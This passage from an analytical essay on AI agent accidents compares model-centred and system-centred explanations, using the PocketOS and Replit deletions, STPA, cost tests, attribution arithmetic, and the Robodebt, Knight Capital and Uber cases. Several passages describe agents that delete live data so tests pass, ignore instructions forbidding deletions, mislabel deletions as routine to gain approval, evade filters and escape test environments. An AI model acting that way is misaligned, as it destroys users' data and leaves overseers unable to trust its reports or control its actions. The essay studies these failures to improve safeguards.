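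| Head of engineering | The engineers and their permissions | Who holds the database password, which commands need approval, deadlines | Incident reports |
| Chief executive | The engineering department | Budget, release dates, hiring | Sales, complaints, outages |
| Hosting company | What a command can do to stored data | Confirmation steps, delays before deletion, location of backups | Support requests |
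| Model developer | The model inside the agent | Training, tests, updates | Usage data, customers' reports |
| Regulators and courts | All of these companies | Reporting duties, liability | Accident reports, lawsuits |

The loss is the hotels' bookings. One hazard is that a single command can reach both the live data and every copy of it, and the matching constraint is that no single command may do so. The next table applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to one command from the agent and one from the engineer.

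| Kind of unsafe action | Agent deletes a storage volume | Engineer approves a command |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not given | A temporary copy of guests' passport details stays online | An urgent repair waits while a fault corrupts new bookings |
| Given when harmful | The volume holds the live bookings | The engineer relies on a summary that names the wrong volume |
| Wrong time or order | The old database goes before the copy to the new one is complete | The approval comes before the nightly backup has finished |
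| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A clean-up of test data carries on into live data | An approval meant for one command stays in force all day |

The agent could delete the live bookings for different reasons. Its process model may be wrong because the live volume and a test volume have similar names. Its feedback may be poor because the hosting company's reply doesn't show which customers a volume serves. Or it may correctly identify the volume as live but delete it because it has orders to make the software pass its tests by six o'clock, and an empty database makes them pass.

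These scenarios suggest several new rules. The agent's password could work only on the test database. The hosting company could keep deleted volumes for three days and store backups under a separate account. An approval could expire after one command. Each rule would protect the bookings whether the agent guessed, misread a name or took a shortcut. This method is attractive in practice because the company can prevent the damage without knowing why a model misbehaves.

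The analysis can also find faults that a test of the model would never reveal. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out safety analysis. Its diagram places the language model and an on-call engineer side by side as controllers. The analysis identified hazards including an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors. But the researchers were analysing their own tool, and a list of hazards is weaker evidence than a fall in accidents would be.

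STPA is also laborious. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 commands. With four kinds of unsafe action for each command and four scenarios for each unsafe action, the analysis covers 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. The booking company has seven controllers and more than 20 commands, and its engineers would have to update the analysis whenever a supplier changed something.

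The method also does not show how likely any scenario is. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) reviewed standards, textbooks and research on risk evaluation and found no formula with an explicit term for how people, organisation and technology work together. The traditional formula lists accident scenarios, each with a likelihood and its consequences. They propose adjusting it by a number between 0 and 2. A value below 1 means the arrangement is well matched and lowers the risk, while a value above 1 means it raises the risk, as when untrained operators use a good monitoring system. Their example is an AI system that warns a control room when hydrogen is about to reach a flammable concentration while a ship is refuelling.

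The proposal helps identify what the component view lacks, but doesn't yet supply it. Flehmig and colleagues leave open how to calculate the number. If their multiplication sign has its ordinary meaning, even the worst-run organisation can at most double its risk, whereas in the three-barriers example a shared weakness raised the chance of joint failure about a thousandfold. They also consider only AI that advises human operators, not agents that act on their own.

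### What a model can know

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar view in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email itself may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could make the model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

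Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of other misuse. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask only for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context later. They cite research in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did. They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites, belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so training a model to refuse such requests is important.

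The essay is, by its own description, primarily about misuse, although it is often quoted as if it covered every kind of AI risk. It says the argument also applies to many accidents and cases of reward hacking, "though less strongly", but does not work out how. For agents, the argument may be weaker still. A model that writes a phishing email lacks context, but an agent with access to a database can often look up whether a volume is live. If its instructions forbid deletions, it already has the most important fact, though it may be unable to discover how the hosting company stores the backups. Ignorance of context therefore excuses some of an agent's harmful commands, but not those its instructions expressly forbade.

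In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the same two writers extend the position to AI in general. "Normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, by methods that do not depend on a technical breakthrough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, objects that they move from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that it is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair as far as agents are concerned, because the speed at which companies adopt agents has no bearing on what an agent does once a company has adopted one. (The critic nevertheless thinks that their policy conclusions may be correct.)

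People who hold the component view disagree about who should be responsible for preventing harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, want governments to invest in defences throughout society. They are wary of limits on what AI companies may release, partly because such limits fall on companies that are "not directly responsible" for what malicious users do. That describes phishing reasonably well, but it is a poor description of the booking company's case, which involves no malicious user. Kroll and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that current safety practice often pushes responsibility down to front-line developers and the people who use AI tools.

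### How incentives weaken the controls

Incentives help to explain why controllers don't do what a diagram of the system shows they should. Suppose the booking company can save $30,000 a year in staff time by switching off the agent's approval prompts, but this adds a 2% yearly chance of a deletion that costs $3 million. If the company would bear $500,000 of that loss and the hotels the rest, the company's expected loss is $10,000 a year, so switching off the prompts looks profitable even to a careful company that knows the odds. The expected loss to everyone together is $60,000 a year, twice what the company saves.

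Real companies seldom know the odds and tend to underestimate them. Kroll and colleagues explain this by noting that managers often make up time on late projects by cutting safety margins. They say competition makes this worse, and they cite talk of an "AI race" as an example. They also list warning signs inside AI companies: staff targets that reward releases and growth, safety reviewers who cannot block a launch, and trial versions released as if they were finished infrastructure.

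Warnings may not help if nobody wants to hear them. The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank found in a test that rising interest rates could sharply reduce the value of the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. In her study of the Challenger space shuttle, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. At the booking company, an engineer might see 40 approval prompts a day and approve every one. After a month without trouble, the head of engineering might let the engineers turn the prompts off.

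Keeping the prompts may only give the company somebody to blame. Kroll and colleagues use the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, the nurse whose job is to catch its mistakes misses this one, and the hospital blames the nurse. People who supervise a mostly reliable machine also lose the habit of paying attention, so a human check may reduce the risk much less than it appears to.

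Incentives also affect what companies try to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer who tests its own model by building the best possible hacking system out of it may learn that criminals could do the same and that no change to the model will stop them. The developer then has to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model, so it has a reason not to run the test. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a better incentive to test for problems they can fix by retraining the model. Their argument gives some support to tests of how agents behave, since developers can at least try to train away an agent's habit of ignoring prohibitions.

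Kroll and colleagues chose their cases because disasters had happened, which limits the evidence. They left out the many companies that also rush, reward growth and ignore bad news without having a disaster. The study shows convincingly that these conditions can contribute to a catastrophe, but not how much they increase the chance of one.

Companies can sometimes correct their own incentives. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, a practice large internet companies use to keep their services running. Its main tool is the error budget, the amount of downtime that managers agree in advance to tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When engineers have used up that budget, the company delays new features. By this standard, the PocketOS outage would have used up about three and a half years'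 allowance at once. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but companies that take the practice seriously deliberately make this difficult. Kroll and colleagues think the practice works mainly because reliability engineers campaigned for managers to commit in advance to putting a long-term reputation for reliability ahead of short-term pressure to release new products. A company can bind itself like this when it has a long-term business interest in doing so, such as avoiding downtime. When safety conflicts with the company's interests, as it may when the damage falls mainly on the hotels, they argue that outside forces such as regulation must bind it.

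### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about law and AI, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He accepts many of their points but rejects the blanket statement in their title. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times it makes more sense to intervene on the surrounding system or the place of use. Choosing well takes skill and care, and ruling out either kind of intervention in advance doesn't help.

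O'Keefe asks where people should act, while his opponents also ask what anyone can learn by studying a model alone. Someone could think that a model's safety depends on its use and still think that retraining it is the best remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor concede something close to this when they say that training and testing models are not useless. The two sides still disagree about how often the model is the right place to intervene.

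Some evidence supports O'Keefe. FAR.AI, a research organisation, asked leading models to persuade people of harmful things and counted how often they tried. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in roughly a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports a later round with three newer models, which their makers have since replaced. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including some about mass murder. Since the researchers put the same kinds of request to each model, most of the difference presumably comes from the models. However, the models could recognise these requests as harmful without any outside context, so the results are weak evidence about phishing emails.

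Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort methods for restricting what a model can do into three layers. Developers can select the training data, alter the trained model, or place filters around it after release. The first two change the model itself. Siddiqui and colleagues treat all three as useful, which fits O'Keefe's reply better than it fits a general rule against looking for safety in the model.

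A defender of the component view can respond to the persuasion results by saying that Google trained Gemini 3 Pro, tested it and chose to release it, so the failure belongs to Google and its incentives. This is true, but a defender could give the same kind of answer about any result.

### Can a human cause always be found?

People designed, bought or failed to switch off every harmful machine, so anyone determined to blame the human system will always find a choice to blame. Even if no agent had deleted the PocketOS data, the founder would still have chosen the hosting company, and somebody would still have chosen to store the backups beside the data. If no possible accident could contradict the claim that human choices are to blame, nobody can use it to work out what to expect or what to fix.

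Some statements of the component view are open to this charge. Kroll and colleagues, following Perrow, write that when a system fails, it does so because failure was already one of its possible behaviours. Any accident would confirm that claim. They treat unexpected behaviour similarly, as a kind of surprise that engineers also met in older machines, and mention a space shuttle mission in which a crack turned one electronic part into another.

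The best reply is to count a human choice as a cause only if changing it would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost. A precaution passes this test if it costs less per year than the loss it would be expected to prevent. In the booking company example, a 2% yearly chance of a $3 million deletion is an expected loss of $60,000 a year. These figures and the costs below are invented.

| Change | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented | Passes? |
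|---|---|---|---|
| Store a backup under a separate account | $2,000 | $57,000 (the chance of a permanent loss falls to 0.1%) | Yes |
| Switch the approval prompts back on | $30,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Pay engineers to check everything the agent does | $200,000 | At most $60,000 | No |
| Stop using agents | $400,000 | $60,000 | No |

The test rules out the choices that make the objection seem strong. The decision to use agents precedes every accident with an agent, but it does not count as a cause in this example because avoiding it would cost far more than it would save, whereas the decision to store the backups beside the data does count. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a related idea, the least-cost avoider principle, by which the law places the burden on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

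One difficulty with the test is deciding whose costs to include. The prompts pass the test if the hotels' losses count, but fail if the company considers only its own $10,000. Hindsight is another difficulty, because investigators who know that a deletion happened will tend to think it was more likely than 2%. More precautions will then seem worthwhile than anyone could have justified beforehand.

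A more serious difficulty is that people also train models. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of such deletions by retraining the model at a cost of $5 million a year, spread over 10,000 similar customers. That is $500 per customer, against an expected saving of $30,000, so retraining is easily worth the money. If a defender counts retraining as another change to the human system, then once again no accident could count against the view. To make a claim that could be wrong, the defender has to say that changes outside the model usually prevent more harm for the money than changes to it. That claim would be doubtful if investigators kept finding harms that a differently trained model would not have caused, but that no affordable permission, backup or deadline would have prevented.

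### A controller with goals of its own

It is less obvious whether Leveson's method can handle a software controller that picks its own goals, but in one respect it plainly can. The method was always meant to include people as controllers, and people have goals that appear in no design document, such as going home early or impressing a new manager. The four kinds of unsafe control action are defined without reference to goals, so an analyst can apply them to an agent's commands without deciding what the agent is pursuing. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* already uses the method to study how people might lose control of AI, the risk that most troubles those who treat AI decisions as a separate category.

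STPA is harder to apply to AI agents when the analyst writes the loss scenarios. In most of the booking company's scenarios, better information would have prevented the agent from causing harm. But the agent that empties a live database to make its tests pass has an accurate process model. STPA allows for a controller whose way of choosing commands is faulty, and an analyst could put this case there. With ordinary software, engineers can then read the code and find the fault. Nobody can read how a trained model chooses in that way, so the analyst would have to run the model many times and count how often it makes the faulty choice. Alongside the entry for what the agent's process model contains, STPA would need an entry for what the agent is in effect pursuing, filled in with figures from those tests.

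The feedback arrows would need attention too. In the first table, the engineer supervises the agent by reading its logs and summaries. If the agent writes those summaries, it controls some of the information that the diagram shows going to the engineer. It could get a deletion approved by describing it as routine maintenance. Human employees can do this too, so auditors collect evidence that the employee cannot edit. The booking company could do the same by having the hosting company send its own record of each command straight to the engineer.

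An analyst would also have to repeat the analysis after adding each safeguard. Since an agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different command, each new rule changes which of the remaining scenarios are likely. A new version of the model can also change this, even if the company has altered nothing, so the analyst should record which version the analysis covers.

The hardest thing to add is a complete list of commands. STPA works through the commands in the diagram, and a valve or a braking computer has only a few. An agent with a general command line can write and run new programs, so no analyst can list everything it might do. The booking company would have to restrict the agent to a short list of permitted commands before the analysis could cover them all, and the agent would lose some of the freedom that made it useful.

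## What each view predicts, and why causes cannot simply be divided

Both views can explain the PocketOS deletion after the event, so comparing them requires knowing what each predicts before anything goes wrong. The component view needs such predictions because someone can always find an earlier human choice to blame, and the separate-category view needs them because its defenders could describe any harmful output as the model's own choice.

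### Six predictions

The table states both views in a strong form, and few people would accept either column in every row.

| Observation | Separate-category view | Component view |
|---|---|---|
| Several models in one setting | Rates of harm differ widely | Rates of harm are similar |
| One model in several settings | Some harm persists even in well-run settings | Rates differ widely and come close to zero in well-run settings |
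| More capable models with the same tasks, permissions and supervision | Harm stays level or rises | Harm falls, because better tools make fewer mistakes |
| A new safeguard | Agents shift to routes it does not cover | Harm falls by about as much as past incidents suggest |
| A repair after an accident | Changing the model prevents a recurrence, and changing only the setting does not | Changing the setting prevents a recurrence, and changing only the model does not |
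| A competent person in the agent's role | Would have acted differently | Would probably have done the same |

The effects in the first two rows can both be large. If harm varies a great deal between models and also between settings, each view's prediction is correct and neither view refutes the other.

A fair test of the capability row keeps the work and the supervision the same. Companies give better models harder tasks and wider permissions, so harm could rise with capability even if the models had become no more inclined to cause it. Even in a fair test, a newer model might attempt forbidden actions more often, or it might attempt them just as often and succeed more. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) separates these possibilities by splitting the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, which is the ability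 to continue despite outside checks. All three describe the model, but what a model can carry out depends partly on its permissions, and what it can evade depends on the monitor, so the last two can only be measured in a particular setting.

For the safeguard row, a company has to write down in advance how many harmful commands it expects to get through. Suppose a new filter would have caught 80 of last year's 100 harmful commands. If the agents' behaviour doesn't change, about 20 should get through next year on the same workload. If 45 get through, the agents have probably found ways around the filter.

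A successful repair does not prove what caused the failure. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them. Similarly, a confirmation step might stop deletions that better training would also have stopped. The repair row helps decide between the views only when one kind of repair works and the other fails, for example when a replacement model deletes the same data but a confirmation step prevents the deletion.

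### The substitution test

The last row comes from accident investigation. In the substitution test, investigators imagine replacing the person who made an error with another competent person who has the same training, information and deadlines. If the replacement would probably have made the same error, punishing the individual will not prevent the next accident, so the investigators look for what in the setting led to the error.

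In the PocketOS case, the test seems to count against the model. Most competent engineers with written instructions not to run destructive commands would have asked before deleting a storage volume they were unsure about. The test counts more strongly against the Replit agent, because its instructions required human approval during the freeze. Grigorev's case is less clear, because a contractor who started work after he had removed the safety checks might well have deleted the same data.

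The imagined replacement must know only what the agent knew, which may be less than its operators assume. A long task can produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software around the model replaces the earlier text with a summary. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, found that agents often overstepped their authority when the summary left out the limits on that authority, but not when the summary kept them. A person working from a handover note that omitted a rule would probably have broken that rule too, so the test points to the software that wrote the summary as the cause.

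The same often applies when the feedback was wrong, late or corrupted. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* separates this case from unsafe commands given despite correct feedback. We learn more about the model from the substitution test when the feedback was correct.

Running the test would be better than imagining its result. Suppose 100 engineers do the job in a mock-up and 4 of them delete the live data, while the model deletes it in 30 of 100 runs. The engineers' errors show that the setting makes this mistake easy to make, and the difference of 26 suggests that the model is far more prone to it. A yes-or-no answer would have hidden one of these facts. But some agents do work that has no human equivalent. No engineer could make 1,200 attempts in an afternoon, so it is unclear what "the same role" would mean for a person.

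### Two models in two settings

Suppose a developer tests two models, one cautious and one persistent. Each model runs in a closed setting, where most dangerous commands fail, and in an open setting, where many succeed. The invented figures below show how often a run ends in harm.

| | Closed setting | Open setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 0.1% | 1% |
| Persistent model | 1% | 10% |

The rate rises by 9.9 percentage points from the best case to the worst. Changing either the model or the setting alone adds 0.9 points. If the two effects added up, the worst case would be 1.9%. The other 8.1 points appear only when the persistent model works in the open setting.

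We cannot simply divide the 8.1 between the model and other causes. Biologists have had a similar argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (1974) gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each contributed. The philosopher Northcott later extended this criticism, arguing that analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing the variation in an outcome among several factors, is the wrong tool for measuring how strong causes are.

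One can still impose a division using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. It averages the amount each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be introduced. The persistent model adds 0.9 points if it is introduced first and 9 if it is introduced after the setting has been opened, for an average of 4.95. The same calculation gives 4.95 for the setting, so the two shares add up to 9.9.

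This apparent finding of equal responsibility depends on which model the investigator uses for comparison. Suppose the investigator compares the persistent model with a rival that causes harm in 0.8% of closed runs and 8% of open ones. The Shapley split then attributes about 12% of the rise to the model and 88% to the setting. The split changes only because the investigator chose a worse model as the standard, while the persistent model, the open setting and the harm stay the same.

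The choice of scale matters just as much. In ratios, the persistent model multiplies the risk by ten in either setting, and the open setting multiplies it by ten for either model. Together they multiply it by a hundred, which is the full rise from 0.1% to 10%, so no joint part remains to divide. Neither scale is wrong, but someone counting damaged databases will find percentage points more natural, while someone predicting how a model will do in a new setting may prefer ratios.

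### Shares that add up to 180%

Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. For each cause, they calculate the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would disappear without it. In the worst case of the example, switching to the cautious model cuts the rate from 10% to 1%, so 90% of the harm is attributable to the persistent model. Closing the setting has the same effect, so 90% is also attributable to the setting. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* confirms that such fractions can add up to more than 100%. A worked example in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* shows that they can fail to add up even when nobody has more than one exposure.

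Subtracting one cause's fraction from 100% therefore does not give the share due to other causes. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes this mistake in breast cancer research, where some reports took a figure of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that the remaining 75% was unexplained. An investigator who learns that a better model would have prevented 90% of the deletions might similarly conclude that the setting accounts for only the other 10%, when in the example it also accounts for 90%.

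*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns shares to combinations of causes, so that the shares add up to 100%. If we divide the worst case similarly, 1% of the harm would have happened anyway, 9% needed only the persistent model, 9% needed only the open setting, and 81% needed both. This is a more accurate summary than an even split, but it doesn't settle whether to blame the machine or the company.

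"Mostly human" and "mostly machine" therefore have no fixed meaning when causes multiply each other's effects. Anyone who uses either phrase has to state the comparison and the scale behind the percentages, and someone else can reasonably choose different ones.

### Attempts and openings

The effects of the model and the setting might multiply because an agent causes this kind of harm only if it attempts something outside its permitted scope and its surroundings let the attempt succeed. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) expresses the chance of an escape at each step as the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt takes effect, so halving either one halves the chance of an escape.

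The figures in the two-by-two table fit this account if each run contains at most one attempt. Suppose the cautious model makes a forbidden attempt in 2% of runs and the persistent model in 20%, and that 5% of attempts succeed in the closed setting and 50% in the open one. Multiplying each model's attempt rate by each setting's success rate gives the four rates in the table.

Bouke warns that this is "not a causal separation" between the agent and its environment. How often an agent attempts forbidden actions depends on which tools it can see and which earlier attempts failed, and an attempt's chance of success depends on which action the agent chose. A model moved to a new setting may therefore attempt forbidden actions at a different rate, and the tenfold pattern would then disappear.

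It can also disappear when an agent can try repeatedly. Suppose a task is impossible within the rules, so a run ends only when the agent escapes or stops. In Bouke's model, if the chances stay constant and the agent has unlimited tries, the probability of an eventual escape is the chance of escaping at each step divided by the chance of either escaping or stopping at that step. The table compares two agents, each with a 1% chance of escaping at each step, before and after the company halves that chance.

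| Chance of giving up at each step | Eventual escape before the repair | Eventual escape after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | about 5% |
| 0.1% | about 91% | about 83% |

The better barrier nearly halves the risk from the agent that gives up easily, but it mostly just delays the persistent agent's escape. A company that tested the barrier only with agents that give up easily would be badly misled about persistent ones, and no single figure for "the effect of the setting" would cover both. If the persistent agent is limited to ten tries, however, the better barrier lowers its chance of escaping from about 9.5% to 4.9%, nearly halving that risk too.

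Counting incidents does not avoid these difficulties. Bouke examined 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026, and in 20 of them the environment had allowed an effect outside the permitted scope. This is weaker support for the component view than it appears, because an unauthorised action normally becomes an incident because something let it through, and the two exceptions were experiments designed to keep any effects inside a test environment. The count could equally support the other view, since an agent also had to make the attempt in each of the 20 cases. The reports do not record how many attempts failed first. Tests are not much better, since only 11 of the 102 evaluations Bouke reviewed kept a scored record separating blocked attempts from successful ones.

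### Which change to make

A company with the persistent model in the open setting can choose a repair without dividing the blame. Suppose its agents make 10,000 runs a year, so that 1,000 end in harm at an average cost of $100 each. Closing the setting costs $20,000 a year, and switching to the cautious model costs $50,000, perhaps because that model stops to ask more often. Either change alone would prevent 900 harmful runs and save $90,000, so the company should start with the cheaper one, closing the setting. Switching models afterwards would prevent only 90 more harmful runs and save $9,000, less than the switch costs. If each harmful run cost $10,000, the second change would save $900,000 and the company should make both.

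The order of the repairs matters here too, because whichever comes first removes 90% of the original harm and the other removes only 9%. Epidemiologists measure this effect with the sequential attributable fraction, which *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* sets out for several risk factors. A manager who judged the cautious model by what it achieved after the company had closed the setting would wrongly conclude that the choice of model hardly mattered.

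A safeguard's reliability can matter more than its price. Engineers under pressure may reopen a closed setting, and a developer's update may change a cautious model's behaviour. For a persistent agent, the company should also check that a new barrier does more than delay the harm.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes controls that the organisation using the agents can apply itself from those that need coordinated action beyond it. PocketOS could have kept a backup elsewhere, but retraining Claude was up to Anthropic, which could do so for all its customers but could not rearrange their backups. The paper also separates prevention from recovery, which limits the damage once a failure has begun. A backup is a recovery measure, so it would reduce the damage from each harmful run but leave all four rates in the two-by-two table unchanged.

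### The position that both levels are needed

Some researchers decline to choose between the views. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes four levels of failure and identifies all four in cyber evaluations where an agent reached real systems. The agent found a way out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected outside systems without permission, and the people running the test supervised it poorly.

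*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki published in October 2026, develops this position for civilisation-scale disasters. The Sienickis distinguish AI-driven risk, which comes from a system's own decisions, from AI-enabled risk, in which AI helps a person who intends harm. Their third category, sociotechnical risk, covers harm from interactions among people, institutions and technology. They stress that the three overlap, because every AI system in use has people and institutions around it. PocketOS could count as both AI-driven and sociotechnical.

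The Sienickis call their method failure-mode analysis. For each route to disaster, they ask what could start it and which barriers would have to fail. Engineers who use the standard method of that name usually also score how often each failure occurs and how easily people can detect it, but the Sienickis do not. For an autonomous system that pursues unintended ends, their factors include its capability, autonomy, outside access, persistence, strategic competence and degree of misalignment, and the weakness of the safeguards. For organisational failure, they keep capability, access and weak safeguards and add the organisation's own vulnerability. They do not multiply all the factors together, because a zero for any one, such as persistence, would wrongly make the total risk zero.

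To illustrate how factors might combine instead, the Sienickis give a formula that adds the factors and their pairwise interactions, then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. They caution that an interaction in the sum may look quite different in the result. For example, when the formula is fitted to the two-by-two figures, the interaction term is only about 0.09, compared with 2.3 each for the model and the setting, although 8.1 of the 9.9 percentage points require both.

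This position treats autonomous behaviour as a distinct route to harm and measures it separately, so its holders have accepted the practical version of the separate-category view. They also have to accept the component view's claim that a model's test score cannot establish that a deployment is safe. The Sienickis argue that assessments should often cover the complete deployed system, including the model, its controlling software, memory, tools, passwords and surroundings.

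Those who hold the both-levels position must also make specific predictions, since saying that everything matters is not enough. The Sienickis leave the weights in their formulas unspecified, so almost any pattern of results would fit the formulas, and they acknowledge that they have not calibrated the framework. But a definite prediction is possible in a particular case. If models and settings interact strongly, the persistent model in the open setting should cause harm far more often than the 1.9% expected from adding their separate effects. If tests found a rate close to 1.9%, one team could work on the model and another on the setting with little need to consult each other.

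The Sienickis suggest measuring narrower quantities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they can then stop it. This testing could be expensive. A company choosing among five models and six settings would have 30 combinations to test. Testing each one 3,000 times, as in the earlier calculation, would take 90,000 runs, and the company would have to repeat many of them whenever a model or a permission changed. In practice it would test only some of the combinations, and the failure-mode analysis includes no rule for choosing them.

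## What investigations of earlier automated failures found

Accident investigations also provide evidence about how software and its setting combine. Investigators can obtain internal documents and question the people involved, which outside researchers can seldom do. But investigators see only the combination that failed, so they cannot measure how often other software, or a better-run organisation, would have failed in the same way.

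### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme through which the Australian government claimed money back from people on welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, made 57 recommendations. The Department of Human Services had devised the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. It checked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on a calculation called income averaging.

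The tax office records what a person earned in a year, but entitlement to benefits depends on income over shorter periods. Income averaging spreads the yearly figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses his job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. His earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and the government bills him for the supposed overpayment.

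The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the Australian trade publication Mortgage Business. It wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

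The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the scheme continued despite several inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. The commissioner, Holmes, also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Prime Minister Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued the day she delivered her report, quotes her overall conclusion that Robodebt was "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms".

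A clerk told to apply the averaging formula would have produced the same false debts, only more slowly, so the substitution test suggests that the software was not the cause. The test does implicate the officials who concealed the legal problem, because an honest replacement would have disclosed it. Particular people can therefore be at fault even when the cause lies in the human system.

### Knight Capital

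Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order-routing software made trades for 45 minutes that nobody had requested, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated and found that the relevant decisions went back nine years (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

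Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It had used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

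In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading began, those seven handled orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

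Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the trading. While trying to fix the fault, staff then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

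The SEC attributed the failure to missing controls and concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented it. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight had fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The firm agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule about such controls.

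The absence of the double-check counts as a cause, because the check would easily have passed the cost test applied to the booking company. Even if it removed only a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $460 million, each check would be worth $4,600, far more than an hour of a technician's work costs.

The router seems to fail the substitution test, but because of a defect rather than a tendency to choose badly. A human trader would have stopped after filling the 212 orders, or at least have asked why they never seemed to be complete. Power Peg had no way to stop and check, and every copy of it would have gone on sending orders. The test is more informative about the technician. Other competent people copying files to eight servers without a written procedure or a second person to check the work would sometimes miss a server, so the test points to Knight's procedures.

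### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasised the emergency brake that engineers had switched off, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, also found a failure in the software. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian.

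| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
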